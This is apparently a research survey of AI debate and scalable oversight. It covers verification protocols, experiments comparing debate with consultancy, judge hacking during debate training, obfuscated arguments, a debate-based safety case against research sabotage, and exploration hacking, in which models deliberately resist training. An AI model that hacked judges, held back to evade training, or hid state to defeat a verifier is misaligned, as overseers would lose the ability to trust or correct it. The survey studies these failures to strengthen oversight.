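It also assumes that every leaf is a different question. If all 1,000 steps in a chain were the same question, one judgment would settle them all. The steps in real arguments often partly overlap, like the 40 drug studies that share patient records, so they can take less work to check.

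The most important assumption is that human judgment is a black box, so that the answers to some questions reveal nothing about the answers to others. This matters a lot for the claim that 8,051 is prime, whose argument has 88 leaves, one for each possible divisor. A checker that treated division as a black box would have to check at least 80 of them to be right 95% of the time. But Bob's fast test doesn't try any divisors and still shows that the number isn't prime.

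Human judgments have patterns too. A reviewer who rejects one drug trial because a third of the patients dropped out will probably reject another for the same reason. The false version in the proof might require this reviewer to judge two nearly identical trials differently. A checker that knew the reviewer's habits could dismiss that version without asking the reviewer. So it may still be possible to build the protocol Barnes wanted, which accepts a long, fragile argument when the debaters could easily find any flaw in it. To find flaws that easily, the debaters would have to know something that connected the leaves.

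Li and colleagues suggest either relaxing the black-box assumption or exploiting the limits on Alice's computing power by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems. Testing her with Bob's own primes was an attempt at the second.

### Checking one AI without an opponent

If a program can play Bob, people may not need a second AI. Chen and colleagues designed protocols for a single AI and a weak verifier because they doubted that developers could rely on one of two debaters to be truthful.

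Barbara, Chiesa and Guan showed in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (2024) that no efficient protocol of this kind can work for every computation that consults a black box, even if the AI has limited computing power. Chen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be ε-robust, meaning that its result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the black box's answers are wrong.

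Suppose an AI reviews a field using a million predicted human judgments, and the review is robust to errors in 1% of them. If the result is false, more than 10,000 of the predictions must be wrong, and 200 random checks would miss them all only about 13% of the time. But the AI might change its records after learning which ones the verifier wants to see. One of the protocols prevents this:

1. The AI records every question and answer, and sends the verifier a short fingerprint of the whole record, which it computes with a cryptographic hash.
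2. It gives a cryptographic proof that the record behind the fingerprint leads to the claimed result. The verifier can check this proof without reading the record.
3. The verifier picks $2/\varepsilon$ entries at random. The AI reveals them and shows that they match the fingerprint, and people check the answers.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the cryptography with developers' ability to save and restore the state of an AI they run themselves. The verifier saves the AI's state after the AI has settled on its record, then restores that state before every question. The AI doesn't remember the other questions, so it can't adjust its answers to them. This fails if the AI can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore.

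They tested the method with the same kind of judge as the first debate experiment, a classifier that guesses a handwritten digit from six pixels. The computation was a majority vote of the classifier's guesses on many random sets of six pixels from one image. As the number of sets rose from 256 to about 67 million, the verifier typically needed only 74 to 80 answers from the classifier. Its chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion. At the largest sizes, the AI's side took about 60 times as long as computing the vote directly.

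This test shows that the method works on a large computation, but it gives little evidence about which real tasks are robust. Guan and colleagues chose images for which the vote was not close. They also point out that the verifier could have estimated a simple majority from about 80 random sets without the AI's help. The protocol becomes useful when a computation does something more complicated with the answers.

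### When one question is enough

Chen and colleagues have another protocol that queries the black box only once and works even for fragile arguments. The black box must be a low-degree polynomial, a formula such as $3x^2 + 2x + 1$ whose highest power isn't too large.

The AI encodes its questions as numbers and finds a polynomial $G$ such that $G(1)$ is the first question, $G(2)$ the second, and so on. It then finds a second polynomial, $F$, that gives the black box's answer to $G(z)$ for every number $z$, including numbers that don't match any of the original questions. To find $F$, the AI may have to ask the black box many more questions than the original computation did. After the AI has committed to both polynomials and proved that they lead to its result, the verifier picks a random number $u$, asks the black box $G(u)$, and checks that the answer is $F(u)$.

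One check is enough because two different polynomials of degree at most $D$ agree at no more than $D$ points. If the AI lies about even one answer, $F$ is the wrong polynomial and gives the wrong value almost everywhere. With a degree of a million and $2^{128}$ numbers to choose from, the chance of missing the lie is less than one in $10^{32}$.

Human judgment probably doesn't have this structure. The random question $G(u)$ is almost never one of the original questions. People can say whether trial 4 or trial 5 has a clear flaw, but there is no trial 4.7. For a database, a formula can define these in-between values, but each value may depend on every entry, so someone the verifier trusts has to compute it. Doing the same for a person would require that person's answers to every possible question. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do this without something like the source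 code of human judgment.

Chen and colleagues hope to extend the method to black boxes that a simple machine learning model could learn, which might suit human judgment better. But a model that predicts people well on ordinary questions could still be wrong on the unusual ones that a dishonest AI would choose.

Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, avoid both robustness and polynomials by having the source digitally sign each answer. The AI then proves that its result follows from signed answers, and anyone can check the proof without consulting the source again. This works well for a database whose owner can sign millions of entries automatically. It saves no human effort if the answers are human judgments, because people must still make every judgment before signing it. A signature shows only where an answer came from, so a signed mistake can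 still ruin a fragile argument.

The protocols of Chen and colleagues also require a fixed procedure for the AI to follow, such as a written plan for a review. They don't provide a way to check an AI on a task that people don't know how to do. In FBS debate, Alice can invent her argument as she goes, as long as people can recognize that each division is valid.

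## Does debate help weaker judges reach the right answer?

Most experiments with AI debaters use a much simpler setup than the protocols above. Researchers tell two existing models to argue for different answers, show the exchange to a weaker judge, and count how often the judge picks the right answer. They don't train the debaters to win, so the results can't show what debaters would do if successful lies earned them a reward.

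Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an assigned answer with no opponent. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. Consultancy represents the worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, when raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Questions about texts the judge can't read

The first clear gains came from reading comprehension. Michael and colleagues ran debates about short stories in which judges saw only the passages the debaters quoted. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters on similar questions. For each argument, another model picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts.

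| Debaters | Judges | Accuracy without help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | People | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Consultancy did well in the second row because GPT-4 was bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended a wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended a right one. Human consultants who defended wrong answers fooled judges 40% of the time.

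Khan and colleagues also found that judges did better as debaters became more persuasive, but worse as consultants became more persuasive. Proponents of debate would hope for this pattern, since training would push an AI to become more persuasive.

Debaters can help a judge who hasn't read a story a lot just by quoting it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate still helps when the judge has the same information as the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated on nine tasks, six of which hid nothing from the judge. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but on the text-only tasks with nothing hidden, it was barely better than letting the judge answer alone. Among the judges, GPT-3.5 improved with debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no statistically significant change. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with debate, as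 did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself.

Kenton and colleagues thought consultancy was probably easy to beat, because it forces the consultant to argue for the wrong answer half the time. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) proposes a measure that matches judge accuracy for debates but not for consultancy, and concludes that earlier comparisons between the two were incorrect.

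In practice, an AI would usually choose its own answer. When Kenton and colleagues looked only at cases where the AI defended the answer it would have given anyway, judges caught wrong answers much more often in debate than in consultancy, but accepted right answers somewhat less often.

### Code, logic and mathematics

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) hid nothing from the judge and let every model choose its own position. One model, the proposer, solves a problem. A second copy of that model, the critic, says whether it agrees with the solution and why, and both then write rebuttals. A weaker judge decides whether the solution is right. They compare this with a version of consultancy in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

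They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver must infer a rule from examples of colored grids. In a companion post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), they added competition mathematics.

The scores below are macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and averages how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. If the proposer is right 61% of the time, a judge who accepts everything is 61% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

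| Subject | Debater and judge | Full debate | One critique, no rebuttals | Consultancy | Solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Math | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
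| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight rows as gains over consultancy: both logic rows, the first two math rows and the first code row. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong solutions they would otherwise have accepted.

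On the math problems, gpt-oss-20B did as well when it saw only the solution (last column) as it did after a full debate. The proposer's defense had misled it, and the critic only reversed that effect. Debate brought large gains over showing the judge the solution alone in three rows and a small gain in a fourth.

The companion post concludes that debate helps only when the judge's ability is above a threshold, which varies by subject. The share of problems a judge can solve alone doesn't determine whether it meets this threshold. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the puzzles by itself and gained a lot from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and gained nothing.

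In the code and logic pairings that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. Elasky and colleagues reviewed a sample of correct verdicts on code and found that gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 67–82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 16–31% of those reached with one. With a critic, it usually summarized the critic's opinion instead. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking were both missing in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

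Even the judges that improved may have relied heavily on the critic. Qwen3.5-35B's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was mostly accepting the critic's opinion without checking it, though the problems the critic gets wrong are probably harder, which would explain some of the drop.

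A commenter who had worked on adversarial debate thought the setup "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", since the critic is free to agree. The commenter also worried that macro-F1 could favor debate, because it favors judges who accept and reject about equally often. The researchers replied with plain accuracy figures for the same five rows, in which debate added about 11 percentage points on both sets of logic puzzles, 7.6 on code, and 2.5 and 5.0 on math. The gains are therefore not just an artifact of macro-F1, though they are modest on math.

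Making the models defend fixed positions seems to work badly on hard questions. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used expert-level questions on which two models had given different answers, one of them correct. When each model had to keep defending its first answer, judges were right 49.2% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. When the models looked together for the source of their disagreement and could change their answers, judges were right 62.1% of the time. This method assumes that both models are honestly trying to find the answer, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest model could defeat it as easily as it could defeat debate.

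### Beliefs before and after a debate

A judge who answers correctly after a debate may have already known the answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) therefore asked judges for their answers before and after the debate.

The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. About half of the human judges started with a false general belief that could lead them to misjudge the statements. For example, someone who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed will probably misjudge claims about how the United States regulated them in the 1970s.

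| Judge | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% | Yes |

People gave 38 right answers out of 92 (41%) before the debate and 53 (58%) afterward. Those who talked to a single consultant went from 51% to 49%. These results are decent evidence that a debate can correct false beliefs, but 58% is not much better than a coin toss. The two groups ended nine points apart, and groups this small could easily differ that much by chance. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy after the debate to 65%.

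The AI judges had less to gain, because most of them had already learned the facts in training. Carro and colleagues also ran a version in which the instructions gave half of the AI judges a false belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50% to 60% and GPT-4o from 54% to 61%, while the other three large models showed no significant change. The paper's title therefore overstates its results, which vary a lot from model to model.

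### Could these experiments have detected obfuscated arguments?

An experiment can reveal obfuscated arguments only if the arguments are long enough to hide a flaw from an opponent who knows the conclusion is false. The dishonest debater also needs a reason to build such an argument and the skill to do it. None of these experiments clearly meets all three conditions.

Most of the debates were short. Carro and colleagues gave each debater three turns of at most 100 words, and they call their task structurally simple because it takes specialized knowledge but few steps of reasoning. Khan and colleagues limited each debate to 900 words, and the honest debater could check any false claim against the story. An opponent can check every step of an argument this short. When Kenton and colleagues cut their debates from three rounds to one, accuracy didn't change significantly, so the debaters probably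 weren't using the later rounds to develop a long argument.

The programming and math problems left more room for hidden flaws. But most of the critics' mistakes on code and logic were accepting wrong solutions, so in those cases they didn't know that the conclusion was false. A critic can also often refute a program with a single input that makes it fail, without finding the faulty line. Elasky and colleagues write that the concern about obfuscated arguments "does not directly apply" to their protocol, because the formal analysis assumes a different kind of debate. This is true of the theorems, but the underlying difficulty could still arise in their setup if a critic were sure that a long solution was wrong and couldn't find the mistake.

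The AI debaters also had little reason to build obfuscated arguments and little skill at doing so. Their developers had trained them to be honest, which Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues both list as a limitation. The proposers on code, logic and math defended their own solutions. Carro and colleagues assigned their debaters fixed statements, which they say tests how debate does on average rather than on the worst claims an AI might choose. Picking the most persuasive of 16 drafts puts some pressure on a debater to mislead, but it is a weak way to search for an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

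The human debaters had the best chance of making obfuscation work. Of the 19 participants, 12 belonged to a university debate team, and they competed on a leaderboard. Michael and colleagues examined all of the debates in which the judge chose the wrong answer, about 24, and labeled only one as hard for an attentive judge to follow. More often, the honest debater overlooked useful evidence or the judge missed a clear argument. This is reasonable evidence that obfuscation is rare when debaters can quote from a short story. However, the researchers acknowledged that their debaters might have missed a strong dishonest strategy or given up on one too early.

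The small sample is another limitation. With 154 human debates, the 84% accuracy has a margin of error of about six points either way. If obfuscated arguments had succeeded in one debate out of 20, the overall figure would barely have shown it. Irving thinks researchers have studied this problem too little because their experiments were too weak to detect it.

### Designing a better test

Barnes's proposed standard, that debate should give the right answer very reliably, would also change how researchers spend their time. To show that one method is better than another by a statistically significant margin, they need many debates, so each one has to be quick and shallow. For example, they would need about 250 debates and 250 consultancies to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 84% and 74% accuracy. Suppose they instead test whether debate is right 99% of the time. If its true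 accuracy is 84%, 20 careful debates would produce about three wrong answers, enough to reject the 99% figure. With so few debates, they could spend much more time on each one and study every failure in detail.

None of the human judges' average scores reaches even the 90% that the OpenAI team aimed for in its physics debates. The judges in Khan and colleagues' study came close with 88%, and the better half of the judges in Michael and colleagues' study all scored at least 90%.

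A very high standard also requires very reliable answer keys. Michael and colleagues estimated that the best possible score on their questions was about 92.5%, because the debaters doubted some of the official answers. Elasky and colleagues dropped three sets of programming and math problems because too many of the answers were wrong.

Better questions would also help. *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls for a collection of debate questions on which a dishonest AI could successfully use obfuscated arguments. If the questions were all factoring problems, which researchers could easily generate by the thousands, judges might just learn to distrust arguments about factors. A more useful collection would contain arguments in ordinary language, like those Barnes and Christiano drew as trees, and would also need honest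 arguments of the same length and shape.

*FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides part of what such a test needs. It contains long solutions to problems in medicine, science, mathematics, coding and the constructed language Lojban, and experts have marked where the flawed solutions go wrong. These notes let researchers check whether a debater found the real flaw or persuaded the judge with a bad objection. Researchers could also look for honest debaters who are confident that a solution is wrong but keep pointing to the wrong step, which is a telltale sign of obfuscation. Since experts found these flaws, strong AI debaters may find them too, so the collection could understate the problem of obfuscation.

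For future experiments, Michael and colleagues recommend questions whose full argument is too long to fit in a debate. They also warn against using only models already trained to be honest as the dishonest debaters, because successful lies might then appear only in much more capable systems, before honest debaters had learned to answer them. They expect that researchers will have to push debaters harder to win before the strongest dishonest strategies appear, and that this may be practical only once AI systems can debate well.

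## What happens when AI systems are trained to win debates

A model that is only instructed to defend a wrong answer may not argue for it as well as it could. Training pushes the model much harder to win. The model writes many arguments, the judge rewards some of them, and each update makes the rewarded kind more common. The model may learn a trick that wins debates, even if nobody intended it and no instruction would have brought it out. A weakness in the judge that affects one debate in a thousand at the start could affect most debates by the end.

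Researchers use the term "judge hacking" for winning a debate by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. Debate training should make this harder because the opponent gains by pointing out those errors, but the opponent can also exploit the judge's errors.

### Early attempts

In 2023, Radhakrishnan at Anthropic trained versions of Claude 2 to argue about passages the judge couldn't read. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing the other's. The debaters became more persuasive, and the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. But Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on the correct answers, and making the debaters stronger had no clear effect on the judge's accuracy.

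In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) raised a judge's accuracy by four percentage points by training only the debaters. The debater, a small Llama 3 model, increased its win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge without an opponent brought no such gain in accuracy. The debaters learned to quote about twice as much from the text, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves.

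However, the debaters' replies to each other seem to have helped the judges little. Judges were right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after reading two one-sided arguments by consultants who never saw each other's work. They did just as well when the debate ended after one turn, before anyone could reply. The experiment therefore barely tests whether an opponent can refute a lie. Arnesen and colleagues also warn that stronger models might discover obfuscated arguments.

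### Training with and without an opponent

Developers increasingly train AI systems using rewards from an AI judge, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tests whether adding an opponent makes this method more reliable.

Alice solves a competition math problem, and Bob reads her solution and writes a critique. A weaker model, which is not trained, reads both and votes eight times on whether her final answer is right. If six votes favor Alice, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. One network learns both roles. For comparison, the researchers also trained Alice without Bob, and with rewards from an answer key, which should give roughly the best achievable result.

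| What determines Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| A judge who sees only her solution | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while her reward kept rising |
| A judge who also sees Bob's critique | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| The answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy leveled off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key, which is only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider debate's stability more important than the size of this gain. Developers with an answer key could stop training when the answers were best, but they wouldn't need a judge. On open-ended tasks they would see only the reward, which kept rising while the answers got worse. Without Bob, Alice learned ways of writing that made the judge trust her whether or not she was right. The judge's written checks also shrank from about 3,000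 words to 500.

Bob learned to hack the judge as well. In early runs with no limit on length, he soon won almost every debate because the judge favored long critiques. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words. They think that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in some way. However, the word limit may leave Bob too little room to explain a subtle error.

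Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, argue that Bob's honesty matters less than Alice's because developers keep only her first answer after training. They compare Bob to a defense attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They still consider his hacking one of the method's main drawbacks, since the restrictions that prevent it could also let flaws in Alice's solutions go unnoticed.

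Alice can improve even while the judge gets worse. Kenton and colleagues report that in a similar experiment by Wells and others, on easier math problems, the solver's accuracy rose while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Both can happen because training favors the answers that the judge accepts more often. If a hacked judge accepts 30% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, it wrongly rejects 70% of right solutions, but Alice still does best by solving the problem.

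The DeepMind team then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. Without a critique, Alice hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critique helped, and letting Alice reply to it helped more, bringing her accuracy close to what she had reached with the normal judge and one critique.

In another test, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and she ended up about as accurate as before. They call this a relatively mild test. Ignoring the instruction was probably the easiest way for her to earn more reward, and a model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might behave differently.

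### Choosing the best of many drafts

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used a cheaper substitute for training runs. For each problem, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model judged every exchange. The researchers then calculated what would happen if a debater drew $n$ drafts at random and used the one that did best with the judge. A larger $n$ imitates longer training because it selects more strongly for drafts that do well with the judge.

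If $N$ drafts are ranked from worst to best, the chance that a debater ends up with draft number $r$ is

$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

The best of 50 drafts has a 2% chance when $n = 1$, an 18% chance when $n = 10$ and a 33% chance when $n = 20$.

The main experiment used 28 questions covering programming problems, grid puzzles and formal proofs in Lean. On the programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone increased the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critique stopped the decline, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Rebuttals also helped on the puzzles, and on both kinds of problem debate helped more than giving Alice more room to think. On the Lean proofs, a rebuttal lowered accuracy, and more thinking helped more than debate did.

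Selecting the most effective critiques and rebuttals produced no measurable improvement. Critics given only instructions worked about as well as critics selected for winning. If this held in general, there would be much less reason to train two opponents against each other.

The DeepMind experiments suggest the opposite. In preliminary runs, critics that didn't learn alongside Alice were no better than having no critic. The results may differ because choosing among 50 drafts is mild pressure, while a long training run gives Alice time to learn what a fixed critic overlooks. Arcadia Alignment also notes that its method can't detect small benefits, and that harder questions might reveal larger ones. With only 28 questions, the null result is weak evidence against training both sides.

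### A test with argument trees

Guan and Hou trained models on prover-estimator debate, using reading questions about long passages. Unlike the experiments above, theirs had the debaters divide claims into subclaims. Their main model had one billion parameters, and they also tried models with three and eight billion. A much stronger model stood in for the human judge.

Bob, who estimated the probability that each subclaim was true, stayed at about 60% accuracy. Alice changed little from her starting model, and her average reward was mostly negative. In the published transcript, her subclaims have little to do with the claim they should support, and Bob's estimates are all close to 50%, even though he could read the passage.

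Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives don't guarantee that a model can learn from them, and say that their models' small size isn't the only reason for the failure. The experiment can't really establish the second point, because the models struggled to divide a claim sensibly or to judge the parts. Guan and Hou don't think their results refute the protocol. The results also don't show whether the protocol stops obfuscated arguments, because the experiment used shallow trees and didn't measure obfuscation.

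### Judge hacking or obfuscation?

A judge can accept a false claim without making any mistake. In the earlier debate about whether 8,051 is prime, the judge correctly found that 37 does not divide it, and Alice won with an obfuscated argument. If she had hacked the judge instead, the debate might have reached the false claim that 83 does not divide 8,051, and she would have gotten the judge to accept it.

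These problems need different remedies. A judge who did the division carefully would stop the hacking but would still accept the obfuscated argument. If Bob had a better way to find factors, he could expose the obfuscated argument, but that wouldn't help with a judge who ignores him when he points to the right number.

The usual measure of judge hacking is how often the judge's verdicts agree with the answer key, but this agreement falls under both judge hacking and obfuscation. The DeepMind transcripts clearly show judge hacking, since both debaters learned to win approval in ways that had nothing to do with the mathematics. They provide much less evidence about obfuscation, because the network that played Bob could solve about three-quarters of the problems itself and so could often work out the right answer and compare.

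When Kenton and colleagues trained Bob with the answer key, he learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. They suspect that the judge was stubborn or inconsistent. Obfuscation could produce the same result, because Bob would know that an answer was wrong but be unable to show the flaw. Expert notes like those in *FindTheFlaws* could distinguish these explanations by showing whether Bob named the faulty step and still lost.

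Keeping critiques short protects the judge from Bob's hacking, but it may make the other problem worse, because it leaves Bob less room to explain a flaw in a long argument.

### When many people make the same mistake

Human judges can also make mistakes that debaters learn to exploit. Asking more people doesn't correct mistakes that most of them share, and neither does a debate that perfectly imitates an examination of the whole argument tree. Irving therefore asks separately whether examining the whole tree would be safe and whether debate training reproduces its result.

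*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, UK AI Security Institute, 2025) weakens the assumption that the judge never errs. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a small share ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. A new rule lets Bob choose up to a share ε of the questions and replace the human answers to them. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives any set of errors within that limit. As with stability, this rejects true claims whose arguments are too fragile.

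Bob can't list every question whose answer he would replace, so the organizers use a saved copy of him, as in cross-examination, and ask it about each question as it comes up. They also test the copy on random questions to check that it doesn't replace too many answers. But the copy may need to have planned a great deal in advance, and Irving doesn't know how to avoid this.

The value of ε also depends on which questions are counted. People might misjudge only one in 1,000 of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer nearly every debate toward the kind people misjudge. Developers can see which questions trained debaters ask, but they still have to assume that people answer most of those correctly.

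A reader objected that Bob could use his whole allowance on the one claim in dispute. Suppose there are a million possible questions and ε is 0.1%, so he may replace 1,000 answers. If only 200 questions bear on Alice's claim, he can replace all 200, and she loses no matter how good her argument is.

The reader also asked how anyone could measure ε without an answer key. The reply in UK AISI's post was that larger teams with more expertise and time could sometimes provide better answers to compare against. Developers could also raise ε until the AI stopped being useful and then lower it a little. This second method would set ε by how much usefulness developers were willing to give up, which may have little to do with how often people are wrong.

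In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk on the same problem, Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy. If nine jurors are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 73% of the time. But if a shared misconception lowers each juror's chance of being right to 40%, the majority is right 27% of the time, which is worse than a single juror.

Experiments with panels of judges have had mixed results. Carro and colleagues found that no way of combining AI judges significantly improved their accuracy, even with more judges. When similar judges discussed a debate, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a wrong minority corrected theirs. In more diverse panels, this pattern reversed.

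### From a theorem to a trained model

A proof that honesty is the best strategy doesn't show that a trained model will be honest. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sets out what else developers would need to show. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, here an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The case needs four claims:

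1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the game.
2. In every such equilibrium, the model gives correct answers almost all the time.
3. The model doesn't become much less accurate once it is in use, because training continues.
4. The errors that remain can't add up to a disaster.

Theorems about debate mainly support the second claim, and only if human judgments are good enough. To assess the first claim, developers can check whether the debaters are still improving. Kenton and colleagues had earlier and later versions of Alice and Bob play each other, and saw little consistent progress after about 40% of training. This suggests that training had stabilized, but the debaters might have reached strategies that small changes couldn't improve, without trying a very different one that would have done better.

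A capable model might even avoid such a strategy on purpose, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, Bob might never raise an objection that would reveal a kind of sabotage he wants to keep hidden. Since he never tries the objection, training can't reward it. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models to do this. The models resisted training on biosecurity and AI research tasks while performing well on related ones. Current leading models that weren't built this way sometimes reasoned explicitly about holding back when they had enough information about their training. The safety case lists several ideas for detecting exploration hacking but no reliable method.

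The fourth claim also needs more than a low error rate. Suppose sabotage takes ten bad actions, and an agent takes 100 actions per project with an error rate of 1%. The agent would average one bad action per project, but it could take none in nine projects and all ten in the tenth. The safety case tries to limit this by resetting the agent's computing environment between projects and checking each finished paper with repeated debates, but still concludes that the overall argument "is not strong with current techniques."

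*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies whether debaters can learn the right answers from verdicts. Earlier theorems usually assumed that the judge's behavior was known, but here the debaters know only that the judge belongs to a set of possible judges. They debate one question after another and see each verdict, but never the correct answer.

In one of their examples, Alice and Bob repeatedly debate the same yes-or-no question, and Alice can use either of two arguments. If she uses the decisive argument, the judge gives the right answer whatever Bob replies. If she uses the weak one, the judge accepts whichever answer Bob's reply supports. Alice picks an answer and an argument at random and keeps both until she loses. One time in four, she starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If Bob's replies happen to support her answer,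 she wins every debate and never learns that she is wrong.

If Bob always attacks Alice's answer, she loses 1.5 debates on average before she settles on the right answer and the decisive argument. But if Bob only tries to limit his losses in the worst case, he has no reason to attack, because in that case Alice has the decisive argument every time and he loses whatever he does. Lechner and colleagues suggest counting only the debates he lost but could have won, which gives him a reason to attack.

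In another example, opposed debaters who do as well as possible under this scoring rule can still be wrong half the time, while debaters who cooperate to learn from the judge make at most one mistake. These tiny, artificial examples prove that a winning strategy can exist without the debaters learning to give correct answers, but they don't show how often this happens with language models.

Wrong verdicts make learning much harder. Suppose cooperating debaters would make at most $d$ mistakes with a perfect judge. If the judge gets $k$ debates wrong, they can make on the order of $k \times d$ mistakes. With $d = 10$ and $k = 100$, that is on the order of 1,000. A learner who saw an answer after every question, with 100 of those answers wrong, could eventually bring its error rate down to about the share of wrong answers. Learning from debates offers no such guarantee, so a judge who is wrong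 1% of the time could leave a model wrong far more often, however long it trains.

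## When can a tool for arguing favor truth over falsehood?

Debate between AI systems rests on an older hope that arguing helps whoever is right. In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, called reasoned debate an "asymmetric weapon" because he thinks it works better for people who are right than for people who are wrong.

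Violence is a symmetric weapon because a punch hurts just as much whoever throws it. Emotional documentaries are symmetric too. A health agency can film a smoker who got lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man who got cancer from asbestos and survived thanks to research the company paid for. Alexander argues that people who rely on symmetric weapons can win only by luck.

But he claimed this advantage only for ideal conditions, where everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise, which he admitted may never occur. He also thought that a productive debate needs two people who want to find the truth and have no audience to impress. AI debate meets neither requirement, because the debaters earn rewards for impressing a judge, so any advantage for the truth has to come from the rules and the arguments themselves.

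### Three costs

Whether a debate favors the truth depends largely on three costs:

- **Making:** what it costs Alice to produce a flawed argument.
- **Locating:** what it costs Bob to find the flaw.
- **Confirming:** what it costs the judge to check the flaw once Bob has pointed to it.

Suppose Alice can write a report with 1,000 steps in two hours. One step is wrong, which makes the conclusion false, and neither debater knows which step it is. Bob needs six minutes to check a step, so finding the wrong one takes him about 50 hours on average. The table shows how several changes would affect these costs:

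| Change | Making | Locating | Confirming | Bob's hours for each hour of Alice's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 hours | 50 hours | 6 minutes | 25 |
| The judge can confirm a flaw instantly | 2 hours | 50 hours | 0 | 25 |
| Both debaters work ten times as fast | 12 minutes | 5 hours | 6 minutes | 25 |
| A false conclusion needs 100 wrong steps | 2 hours | 1 hour | 6 minutes | 0.5 |
| Software checks each step in one second | 2 hours | 8 minutes | 0 | 0.07 |

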